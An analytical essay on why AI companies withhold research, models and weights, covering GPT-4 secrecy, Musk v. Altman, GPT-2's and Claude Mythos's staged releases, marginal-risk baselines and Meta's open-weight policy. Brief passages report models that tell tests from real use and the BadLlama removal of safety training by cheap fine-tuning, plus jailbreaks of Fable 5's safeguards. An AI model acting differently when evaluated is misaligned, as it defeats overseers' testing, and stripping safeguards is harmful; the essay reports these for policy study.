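The company's mission statement has changed in a similar way. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's tax form for 2024 omits the word "safely", which Fortune found in every earlier filing. That may overstate how constant the wording had been, since the 2016 mission reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison refers to "safe AI technology" instead. A shorter mission statement is weak evidence about how a company behaves, but OpenAI cannot easily defend its secrecy as fulfilling old documents if it keeps removing words from them.

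### Google DeepMind's tighter review

Google DeepMind also became more secretive. In April 2025, after speaking to current and former staff, Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris of the Financial Times reported in *DeepMind slows down research releases to keep competitive edge in AI race* that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. DeepMind now held back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Former researchers said the company was most reluctant to release ideas that competitors could use, or results that made its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

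The clearest case of mixed motives was a paper about weaknesses in ChatGPT. An employee told the newspaper that DeepMind had blocked it because publication might look like a hostile act against OpenAI. A person close to DeepMind denied that the company blocked papers on security flaws, and said that it published them under a responsible disclosure policy, which gives the affected company time to fix a flaw first. Such policies are standard in computer security and have an obvious safety purpose, but they also give a company a respectable reason to delay a paper it would prefer not to publish. A deadline helps to distinguish safety from other motives, because safety no longer explains the delay if a paper is still unpublished long after the flaw is fixed.

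Unlike OpenAI's openness, DeepMind's was largely a custom. The company had not put the idea in its name or founding documents, so researchers who had come to expect openness might be disappointed but could not cite a broken promise. DeepMind also seems to have relied less on safety to explain the change. The person close to DeepMind told the newspaper that the new rules would keep researchers from spending time on work that the company would not approve for strategic or competitive reasons. That explanation is at least frank, and it suggests that a laboratory facing OpenAI's competitive pressures would have become more secretive even without a safety qualifier to invoke.

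### Was safety a pretext?

Critics of OpenAI's secrecy often suggest that its safety reasons were a cover for commercial ones. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. OpenAI gained commercially by withholding the details of GPT-4.
2. It gave no evidence that publishing them would have been dangerous.
3. Therefore safety was a cover for the commercial motive.

There is little doubt that OpenAI gained from secrecy. It created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and according to the Fletcher School at Tufts University, Microsoft's investment in it grew from an initial $1 billion to more than $13 billion by 2024. Investors who expect profits have a reason to want trade secrets. By May 2026 the company was worth $852 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026), although nobody can say how much of that came from secrecy. The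 lead that secrecy protected may have been short, since only four months after GPT-4 appeared, the White House listed models from Anthropic and Google beside it as examples of the frontier. Still, Sutskever named competition as the main reason for secrecy, so OpenAI evidently thought it had some value.

The complaint about evidence is also mostly right. Companies sometimes cannot publish their evidence because it is itself dangerous, but OpenAI could have explained how disclosing a model's size or training method might lead to harm without disclosing either.

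OpenAI's best explanation for withholding its methods would probably have been the risk of a race between laboratories. In its account of GPT-4's risks, OpenAI worried that competition between laboratories could lower safety standards and speed up development. If technical details help other laboratories catch up, publishing them speeds up the race and leaves less time for safety work. This is a serious argument, but it is awkward for OpenAI to rely on, because a rival that builds a comparable model sooner causes both this harm and a commercial loss for OpenAI. An outsider therefore cannot tell which of the two OpenAI was trying to prevent.

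Later disclosures by other companies partly test whether publishing such details is dangerous. In July 2024, Meta published the size of its largest Llama 3.1 model, which it presented as comparable to GPT-4, and the amount of text and computing power used to train it. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, published a detailed account of its V3 model that December. No one has traced a disaster to those technical details. However, both disclosures came more than a year after GPT-4, when many laboratories already knew how to build such models. If the disclosures sped up the race between laboratories, that effect would also be hard to see in any single event. They weaken the case for keeping such details secret indefinitely, but are weaker evidence about whether OpenAI was right to withhold them in March 2023.

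Even if the first two steps are correct, the conclusion does not follow, because having a commercial reason for a decision does not make a safety reason insincere. There is also direct evidence that the safety concern was real. Sutskever raised it privately in 2016, and OpenAI announced it in the Charter in 2018, before it had a for-profit arm. OpenAI also put "the competitive landscape" first in its explanation, which it would hardly have done if it wanted to hide its commercial motive.

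So the simple charge of pretext seems wrong. But OpenAI's critics can make a better argument that does not require anyone to have lied. Given what Sutskever said about the two reasons, OpenAI probably would not have published the details even if they had been perfectly safe.

In the previous section's worked example, the company gained 5 from secrecy alone and lost 15 by invoking the safety clause, so it withheld only the models it thought dangerous. If it had gained 20 from secrecy, it would have withheld every model, including the harmless ones. It might have sincerely believed that some of them were dangerous, but outsiders would have learned nothing about the danger from its decision to withhold one. OpenAI was probably in a similar position in 2023. Its safety reason may have been honest, but the public still could not learn much from it.

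OpenAI's defenders can reply that it gave notice. It announced in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less, so people who relied on GPT-4 in 2023 had no reason to expect details of how the model was built. This is a good answer to the accusation that OpenAI abandoned openness without warning, but a weaker defense of secrecy for competitive reasons. The Charter gave safety and security as the reasons for publishing less, and OpenAI's earlier mission page had ruled out secrecy for private benefit. On that reading, OpenAI's documents allowed the safety reason, which critics trust least, and the company departed from them by withholding information for competitive reasons, about which it was most candid.

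The commercial motive can also be defended. OpenAI wrote in the Charter that it "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to influence how AGI affects society. If keeping its methods secret helps it stay there, then secrecy serves the mission and is not for private benefit. Some people at OpenAI surely believe this, and it could be true. But nearly anything that makes the company money also helps it stay at the cutting edge. If this defense succeeds, the promise not to keep information private for private benefit excludes almost nothing and is close to what contract law calls an illusory promise.

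### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

A court could have examined OpenAI's founding promises in Elon Musk's lawsuit in 2026, but it decided the case on other grounds. Musk had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years. According to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), he accused Altman and his deputy, Brockman, of betraying a shared vision that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and of turning to moneymaking behind his back. In his first complaint, filed in a California state court in February 2024, he had directly attacked the secrecy around GPT-4. He withdrew it that June and filed a new case in federal court on August 5.

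OpenAI's lawyers argued at trial that Musk's donations came without conditions and that the company had to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind (The Decoder, 2026). The first argument resembles the distinction between a gift and a contract. If Musk attached no conditions, OpenAI owed him no particular conduct in return, whatever it had told the public about its plans.

The jury did not reach that question because, on May 18, 2026, it found that Musk had sued too late. A statute of limitations gives people a fixed period in which to sue after a harm occurs. The American Bazaar gives the cut-off dates for Musk's three claims as August 5, 2021, August 5, 2022, and November 14, 2021. The jury accepted OpenAI's argument that any harm to Musk occurred before those dates. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the claims, saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the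 finding.

The jurors answered only the questions about timing on the verdict form. They made no finding on whether OpenAI had promised to stay open, whether its safety qualifiers excused it, or whether its leaders had acted in good faith. Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026) describes the outcome as avoiding a potentially landmark ruling on whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission. OpenAI won because the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict neither vindicates OpenAI's conduct nor proves Musk's accusations. OpenAI made its decision about GPT-4 in 2023, after all three cut-off dates, so the jury's finding does not show that a complaint about that decision alone would have been too late.

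Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In a statement quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he insisted that the only open question was when Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves. The appeal would concern the same question. Even if Musk won it, a court would still have to decide the merits, and the argument there would probably be mostly about OpenAI's profits and structure, and only secondarily about its publications.

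### The cryptographic findings of December 2026

On December 5, 2026, OpenAI again withheld research, this time together with its main rival, Anthropic. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the affected algorithms and are keeping their methods secret. They saw no immediate threat to the public and said the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers.

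Publishing the method could cause harm because someone could try to improve it and use it against systems that still depend on the old cryptographic algorithms. Replacing those algorithms across the internet is slow, so delaying publication gives defenders useful time. OpenAI never offered an explanation this specific for withholding GPT-4's size or training method.

*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), a report by the security news site The Record, describes how Britain's cybersecurity agency was briefed by the US and then confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency agreed that there was no immediate threat. Its confirmation is good evidence, beyond the companies' own word, that the weaknesses are real, though it does not settle whether the companies should withhold everything they are withholding.

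The companies' incentives also differed from those in 2023. Publishing an attack on widely used cryptography would have brought the two companies great scientific prestige. They gave up some of it by keeping the details secret, though announcing the discovery still advertised how capable their unreleased models are. In the same statement, both companies said they had moved up their own switch to the newer standards to the first half of 2027. This is better evidence that they believe in the danger, because a company that thought the weaknesses were harmless would have little reason to take on that expense.

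The reason for secrecy should also weaken with time. Once important systems have stopped using the affected algorithms, publishing the methods will endanger far fewer people, although messages recorded earlier may remain exposed. If the companies still refuse to publish then, they will need a different reason.

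## Staged release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos

A company that withholds a model for safety reasons may plan to release it later or not at all. In a staged release, the company makes the model available in steps, by model size or by group of users, while it or others study the effects. A staged release and an indefinite refusal can look identical when announced. Outsiders can tell them apart only by whether the company names a next step.

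*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes staged release as a process of predetermined length in which the developer watches for misuse and researches possible harms between steps. The developer also has to keep control of the model in the meantime. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service before publishing the weights, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

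In 2019, OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages, from smaller versions to larger ones. In 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in stages to different groups of users. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who wrote the GPT-2 announcement with five others, later moved to Anthropic, where Amodei is now chief executive.

### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on February 14, 2019. It had trained the model on 8 million web pages to predict the next word in a text. On familiar subjects, GPT-2 could write a reasonable passage about half the time, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. It therefore released only a much smaller version and withheld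 the full model, the training data and the training code.

OpenAI quoted the Charter's prediction that safety concerns would reduce its publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It did not promise to release the full model later, only to discuss the matter publicly again in six months. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) reports that OpenAI changed to a "staged release" in May, three months after the original decision.

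Over nine months OpenAI released four sizes. Researchers at Cornell University measured how credible readers found the text from the three larger ones.

| Parameters | Release in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | not reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI never stated a trigger that an outsider could check. In May it listed factors it was considering, including how easily people could produce coherent text with each model size, how soon others would replicate the model and whether anyone had misused it, but it gave no cut-off for any of them. In August it said it planned to release the full model in a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. It didn't say how much evidence of either would be enough.

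The decision was also OpenAI's, although it gave four research institutions access to the larger models before the public. Its standard contract with these partners contains an unusually tight safety qualifier. A partner had to submit any manuscript to OpenAI 30 days before sending it to a publisher and could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, "which may only be withheld on safety grounds". Because this was a contract, if OpenAI had blocked an embarrassing result, the partner could have argued in court that the reason was not safety. But a partner might have hesitated to sue, since OpenAI could end the agreement on 30 days' notice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral board to choose who gets early access, partly so that auditors would not fear losing it after sharing unflattering results.

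### What the delay produced

OpenAI used the nine months to study misuse and published its findings, along with those of its partners, in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019).

In Cornell's first experiment, researchers gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article and had each model size write 20 continuations. They picked the three or four most readable and showed them to readers, who found the 355-million model's stories credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models reached about 75%, statistically similar to the real article. Choosing the best samples favored the models, so a second experiment used an automatic filter and tested more of the output, which produced the scores in the table. Many readers who noticed errors excused them because the story as a whole seemed plausible.

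OpenAI cited the small last increase in the score, from 6.72 to 6.91, as a reason to release the full model. This is reasoning about marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other models and tools already make possible. This reasoning is weaker when a company releases models by size, because each release raises the baseline for the next, and each small step can look harmless even if the total change is large. From 355 million parameters to 1.5 billion, the score rose by 0.84, more than four times the last increase.

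The evidence on misuse was reassuring but limited. Terrorism researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that misuse was possible by training GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, after which it produced consistent propaganda for each ideology. But when OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organizing hate movements, it found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no sign of anyone writing the code to carry it out. The people discussing misuse showed little technical understanding. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not see what sophisticated criminals or states were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with the model.

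Solaiman and colleagues thought the talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May, had been prompted by media attention after the announcement. If they were right, OpenAI's public warning drew the interest of some of the people it was worried about. Those people were apparently not very capable, but a company with a more dangerous model should probably consider this a drawback of warning the public.

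Detection was harder than OpenAI had hoped. A simple detector identified text from the smallest model with 88% accuracy and text from the largest with 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. A better detector reached about 95% on the largest. OpenAI thought a working system would need 99.9% or more. When most text is human-written, even a small error rate can make most flags wrong. If GPT-2 wrote 100 of 10,000 posts on a website, a detector that was wrong about 5% of each kind would flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of the flagged posts would be machine-written. With an error rate of 0.1%, the share would be about 91%.

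### The replications

OpenAI expected from the start that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first. By August it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated the model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had intended to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their model's weights. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, reports that the students had no previous experience in language modeling. They adapted code from Grover, a similar model, rebuilt the training data from links on Reddit, and used about $50,000 worth of computing time. Their model performed similarly to GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. They argued that withholding large models mostly hurts defenders, because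 such models were the best tools available for spotting generated text.

The students also tried several times to reach OpenAI's researchers with technical questions, without success. OpenAI complained that it was largely unable to find out how replication efforts were going. Staged release depends on other capable groups holding back too, and in 2019 the groups had no reliable way to talk to each other.

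After the Brown release, withholding the full model could no longer do much to prevent harm, but OpenAI still waited until November. It acknowledged that larger language models had appeared since August but said it was continuing its original plan to give others a "test case" of a complete staged release. For the last two months or so, OpenAI was openly withholding the model mainly to set a precedent.

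### Was GPT-2 a false alarm?

The day after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* that academic language researchers had reacted mostly negatively. They said that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention. The EFF, a digital rights group, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up, but did not say whether withholding the model was wrong.

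OpenAI had given its critics some grounds for complaint. It let selected news outlets try a demonstration version, according to Fortune (2025), while most researchers had only the small model. Its announcement ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs. The EFF's complaint was fair in February, when OpenAI had samples and a list of fears but no study of misuse, though it was much less fair by November.

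Staged release also had defenders from the start. An essay in The Gradient, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that researchers needed to consider how people might misuse what they released. Clark told MIT Technology Review that if researchers ever build artificial general intelligence, they will need many past examples of handling high-stakes research, and that someone has to create those examples where none exist. His argument does not depend on GPT-2 having been very dangerous, because a laboratory that waits until it has a dangerous model to negotiate access agreements and organize outside testing will probably do both badly.

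Staged release spread a little. The Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Grover in stages, and Hugging Face held back some of its own models. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, thought staged release achieved little with GPT-2 because the model was easy to replicate, but that it might set a useful precedent. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, praised the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

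Etzioni's distinction seems right. A rehearsal is useful, but people who hear an alarm and later learn it was a rehearsal may ignore the next alarm. OpenAI was honest about its uncertainty, but the story of an AI too dangerous to release was always going to reach more people than OpenAI's doubts.

In hindsight, OpenAI overestimated how soon people would misuse a model like GPT-2. Clark later came close to conceding this. Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, quotes him comparing the problem to trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right. Willison added that by then anyone could train a model of that class for about $20. People still disagree about the episode. In 2025 Fortune reported that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy lead who had worked on the release, accused the company of rewriting its safety history.

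OpenAI was not selling GPT-2, so it gave up no revenue by withholding the model, and it gained a great deal of attention. Outsiders in 2019 therefore could not infer much about the model's danger from OpenAI's decision. The later studies and replications were far more informative.

### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

In *Project Glasswing* (April 7, 2026), Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not put on sale. Anthropic said the model could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security.

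A company has an unusually good reason to stage the release of a model that can find software flaws. Attackers and defenders both want that ability, but a flaw stops being useful to attackers once users have installed a fix. If defenders get the model first, they can fix some flaws before attackers can use it to find them. With GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI could offer defenders only time to study generated text and get used to it.

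Anthropic made Claude Mythos available to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

Anthropic did not plan to release Mythos Preview to the public. It hoped eventually to release other models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it intended to test those safeguards first on a less capable model. It was therefore staging the release of the model's capabilities rather than the model itself. General release depended on adequate safeguards, but the announcement did not say how Anthropic would measure adequacy.

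Anthropic supplied more evidence than OpenAI had at first. It described some of the flaws that developers had already fixed. For many of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a document. Nobody can work out the document from its hash, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that the two match. This prevents a company from inventing a discovery afterward, although it does not show that the flaw was serious. Anthropic also published a 244-page model card, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, it had never published one for a model it was not selling.

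### Outside tests and partners' results

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model soon after the announcement. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, gives a success rate of 73% on expert-level exercises in breaking into test systems. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it estimated would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best. The institute tested a newer version a month later. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that this version finished the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts, completed a second one that no earlier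 model had completed, and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

These results are good evidence of a real advance, and they come from testers who do not sell models. The institute acknowledged that the simulated networks had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so it could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

The simulations tested breaking into weak networks, which is slightly different from Anthropic's main concern, that the model could find unknown flaws in software that experts have examined for decades. The partners' results are more relevant to that concern. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, Anthropic said that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The total comes from Anthropic, but the partners were searching their own code and had little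 reason to exaggerate its flaws.

In June, Anthropic did not say how many of those flaws the partners had fixed, which would be the most useful number for judging the delay. It said that checking, reporting and fixing flaws had become the bottleneck. A list of 10,000 unfixed flaws does not make anyone safer, and it would be very dangerous if it leaked. The discovery of the flaws is better evidence for Anthropic's account of the danger than for its account of what the delay achieved.

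Sceptics have argued that other models could find many of the same flaws. If so, withholding Mythos Preview gave less protection than it seemed to. But in a fair comparison, the other models would have to search a whole program unaided. Recognizing a flaw in lines someone has already pointed out is much easier, since most of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. The institute gave Mythos Preview and its rivals the same simulations, so its comparison is more informative, at least about attacks on networks.

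### One week in June

In the same June 2 post, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. It wrote that general release would require highly robust safeguards, which it and, to its knowledge, all other developers "have yet to develop".

One week later Anthropic released a model of this class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the two versions it launched on June 9. Fable 5, for general use, had safeguards against hacking and questions on sensitive biology. Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went to organizations that already had Mythos Preview.

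The two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic may have meant that it lacked safeguards precise enough to stop attackers without obstructing legitimate security work. It had said that doing both was the hard part, and it later acknowledged that many users found Fable's safeguards too broad. Perhaps it gave up precision to release sooner. But by its own account, it and outside testers had spent the weeks before the launch attacking Fable's safeguards, so it must already have had them on June 2. A reader of that day's post would have expected a general release to be months away. Because Anthropic had never said how good the safeguards had to be, nobody outside the company could check whether they had become good enough or Anthropic had lowered its standard.

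The release lasted three days. On June 12, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, as the Free Press Journal reported, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter did not specify the danger. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around the model's safeguards. It had reviewed a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, and it said other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Ten days earlier, the president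 had ordered officials to set up a voluntary framework for early government access, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026).

Anthropic's objection is persuasive if it described the demonstration accurately, but it had a product to defend. Anthropic had also said that no tester had found a jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking abilities, but that someone probably would eventually. Its safeguards were meant to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive and to catch the people who used them. A government official could honestly judge those safeguards insufficient for a model that, two months earlier, Anthropic itself had called too dangerous to sell.

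The Commerce Department then lifted the controls. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, reports that some US organizations had already regained Mythos 5 under a separate approval. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, nineteen days after the order.

Anthropic could switch its models off because it had kept them on its own computers. OpenAI could not withdraw GPT-2 after November 2019, when anyone could download it. A company that gives access to one group of users at a time can reasonably take a step on weaker evidence, because it can reverse that step as long as nobody steals the weights.

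OpenAI eventually released all of GPT-2 to the public. Anthropic has also made Mythos-class models public, but it still reserves their strongest hacking abilities for people it has vetted. In October 2026, it moved the Glasswing partners into a permanent program with three tiers of access that lets qualified security professionals use its models with fewer restrictions.

### Which four months?

On October 21, Amodei defended Anthropic's record in a post on X. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reported the post under a headline saying that the company had held Mythos back for four months. Amodei counts the four months from February, when Anthropic first had models of this class, to June, when it made one generally available with stronger safeguards.

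The count of four months is accurate, but it is the most that Anthropic's caution could have added, and the real figure is probably lower. Only nine weeks passed between the announcement on April 7 and the launch of Fable 5, and in the weeks before April, Anthropic would have needed some time to test and prepare any new model. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and few people describe that as holding the model back. The count also ends with the release of Fable 5, and Anthropic never planned to put Mythos Preview itself on general sale.

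Amodei wrote, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Later events make this plausible. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. By early October, it said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was eight months after February and only four months after the forecast. If no other rival caught up sooner, up to half of Anthropic's lead in this area had passed before it started selling to the public.

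Based on the same dates, defenders had about six months between the public warning and a model that nearly matched Mythos from a company whose safeguards Anthropic does not control. Organizations that joined in June had four months. That is enough time to fix many flaws in widely used software, but probably not to update it at every hospital and water plant that uses it.

### The charge of publicity

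InfoQ (2026) reported that when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, people on Reddit asked whether it was hype or marketing, and some brought up GPT-2. The suspicion is natural, because a company that calls its model too dangerous to sell also tells investors, customers and potential employees that the model is extremely capable.

If a company withheld a model only for publicity, outside tests should find the model unremarkable, and the company should lose little by withholding it. GPT-2 fits this description fairly well, since two students reproduced it cheaply and OpenAI lost no sales. But publicity does not explain as well the nine months of research that OpenAI organized and published, which included results that weakened its own case for withholding the model.

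For Mythos Preview, the charge is much weaker. The AI Security Institute found that the model could do things no earlier model had done, and the partners found flaws in their own products. Willison (2026) wrote that restricting the model to security researchers under Project Glasswing "sounds necessary to me." Anthropic also gave up whatever it could have earned from general sales while it was ahead.

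That cost may be smaller than it looks. The $100 million in credits is valued at Anthropic's own prices, so serving the partners probably cost it less. When the credits run out, partners pay $25 per million tokens (roughly, word fragments) that the model reads and $125 per million it writes, and many of them are large companies that a software supplier would want as customers. One commenter quoted by InfoQ suspected that the model was extremely expensive to use. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve the public in April, it gave up less by waiting. By June it could offer Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, so a lasting shortage seems unlikely, but it may still have lacked the capacity in April.

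Withholding a model is also a separate decision from announcing that it has been withheld, and publicity explains the announcement better than it explains the withholding. Anthropic could have approached the software companies privately. It also had a safety reason to go public, because other developers were going to build similar models and organizations outside the partnership needed time to prepare. But in doing so it let attackers know what would soon be possible, as OpenAI had apparently done on a smaller scale.

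GPT-2 made Anthropic's warning about Claude Mythos harder to believe. People who remembered an AI that was "too dangerous" in 2019 and trivial to build a few years later had some reason for doubt. Evidence about Mythos itself was a better guide, and by mid-April 2026 it included a test by a government institute, whereas OpenAI had nothing comparable for GPT-2 in February 2019.

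## Withheld weights

A company that publishes a model's weights, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, cannot withdraw them later. It can also no longer monitor how people use the model, block suspicious accounts or repair the model's safeguards.

Once a model's weights are published, the main remaining safeguard is its training to refuse dangerous requests. Users can undo this training by fine-tuning the model, which means training it a little further on examples they choose. In 2023, Gade, Lermen and colleagues reported in *BadLlama* that they had removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while preserving its general abilities. A developer deciding whether to publish weights therefore has to consider what the model could do without any safeguards.

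The developer also has to get the answer right the first time, because it can withdraw a hosted model that behaves worse than it did in testing but can't recall released weights. Yet testing is becoming less reliable. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) disclosed that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found more of this awareness in Muse Spark than in any other model it had observed.

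Publishing weights also has large benefits. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. A company that promises to publish weights "if safe" is promising these benefits unless the danger outweighs them, so how it measures the danger matters a great deal.

### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

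Kapoor and colleagues proposed a method for measuring marginal risk, or what a release adds to existing dangers. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes its six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, then works out how much risk and how much defense exist without open models. The analyst then provides evidence of what publishing the weights would add, assesses how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to existing studies of dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little research to say how large the marginal risk was. They also found that some researchers who seemed to disagree had studied different steps under different assumptions.

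The answer depends heavily on the baseline. Suppose a novice who attempts some harmful task succeeds 14% of the time with a new open-weight model.

| Baseline | Success rate without the new model | What the release adds |
|---|---|---|
| A search engine | 5% | 9 points |
| The best open-weight model already available | 12% | 2 points |
| The best closed model, after the novice gets around its safeguards | 20% | Nothing |

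All three comparisons are accurate, but the last is the least convincing, because the closed model's developer can fix the weakness or ban the novice, whereas the new model's 14% is permanent. A company that wants to publish will be tempted to use that comparison.

The middle row best describes the effect of this one release. But if five companies in turn each publish a model that adds 2 percentage points, the success rate rises from 12% to 22%, and each company can truthfully say that it changed little. OpenAI had the same problem with the four sizes of GPT-2, but it could at least consider all four releases together. When the releases come from different companies, no company is responsible for the total. Comparing each release with a fixed baseline, such as the search engine, shows the total, but it also attributes to each new release abilities that earlier ones already provided.

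If a rival will publish equally capable weights in three months anyway, a release today adds three months of access. The earlier access may still be serious if defenders need that time.

According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, most evaluations still do not systematically compare models against such baselines. It adds that a comparison at release cannot show how much harm will follow, since others may fine-tune the model later.

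### Meta's change of course

In July 2024, Meta published Llama 3.1 with a letter from its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. "Meta is committed to open source AI", he wrote, using "open source" to mean open weights, though Meta does not publish everything needed to rebuild its models. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* quotes two of his arguments. His commercial argument was that in a competitive field, giving away any one model does not give away a massive advantage. His safety argument was that open models would be safer than the alternatives because governments and large institutions would have similar models and more computing power, which would let them "check bad actors with less compute".

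Zuckerberg also wrote that the starting point should be whether a model can facilitate more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. This is the strictest baseline in the table, although in 2024 he expected Meta's models to meet it.

In a podcast that April, Zuckerberg had already said that he had not committed to releasing everything, and that Meta would not open-source a model if some qualitative change in its abilities made releasing it irresponsible. TechCrunch cited the remark a year later in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*.

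In *Personal Superintelligence*, a Meta memo of July 30, 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The memo does not contradict the podcast, but it is quite different from the 2024 letter, in which he had presented openness as a source of safety. He now wrote that safety could be a reason to limit openness, but he did not say what ability would make a model too dangerous to publish.

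Meta's releases since then have gone both ways.

| Model | Announced | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at launch |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | October 2026 | Published |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Withheld |

Meta offered Muse Spark through its own app and a private service for selected developers. The launch post does not mention open weights. It says that the model fell "within safe margins" in every category of extreme risk that Meta measured, "given its deployment context". Some of Muse Spark's protections were guardrails in the surrounding system, which a user who downloaded the weights would not have to install, so Meta's finding does not show that publishing the weights would have been safe. Meta also did not say that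 publishing them would have been dangerous.

Two days before the launch, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions of its new models eventually. According to its sources, Meta first wanted to keep some pieces proprietary and ensure that the open versions did not add new levels of safety risk. The first condition is commercial and the second is about marginal risk, and both would delay the release. The Decoder's *Meta plans to open-source parts of its new AI models* adds that Meta would not publish its largest models.

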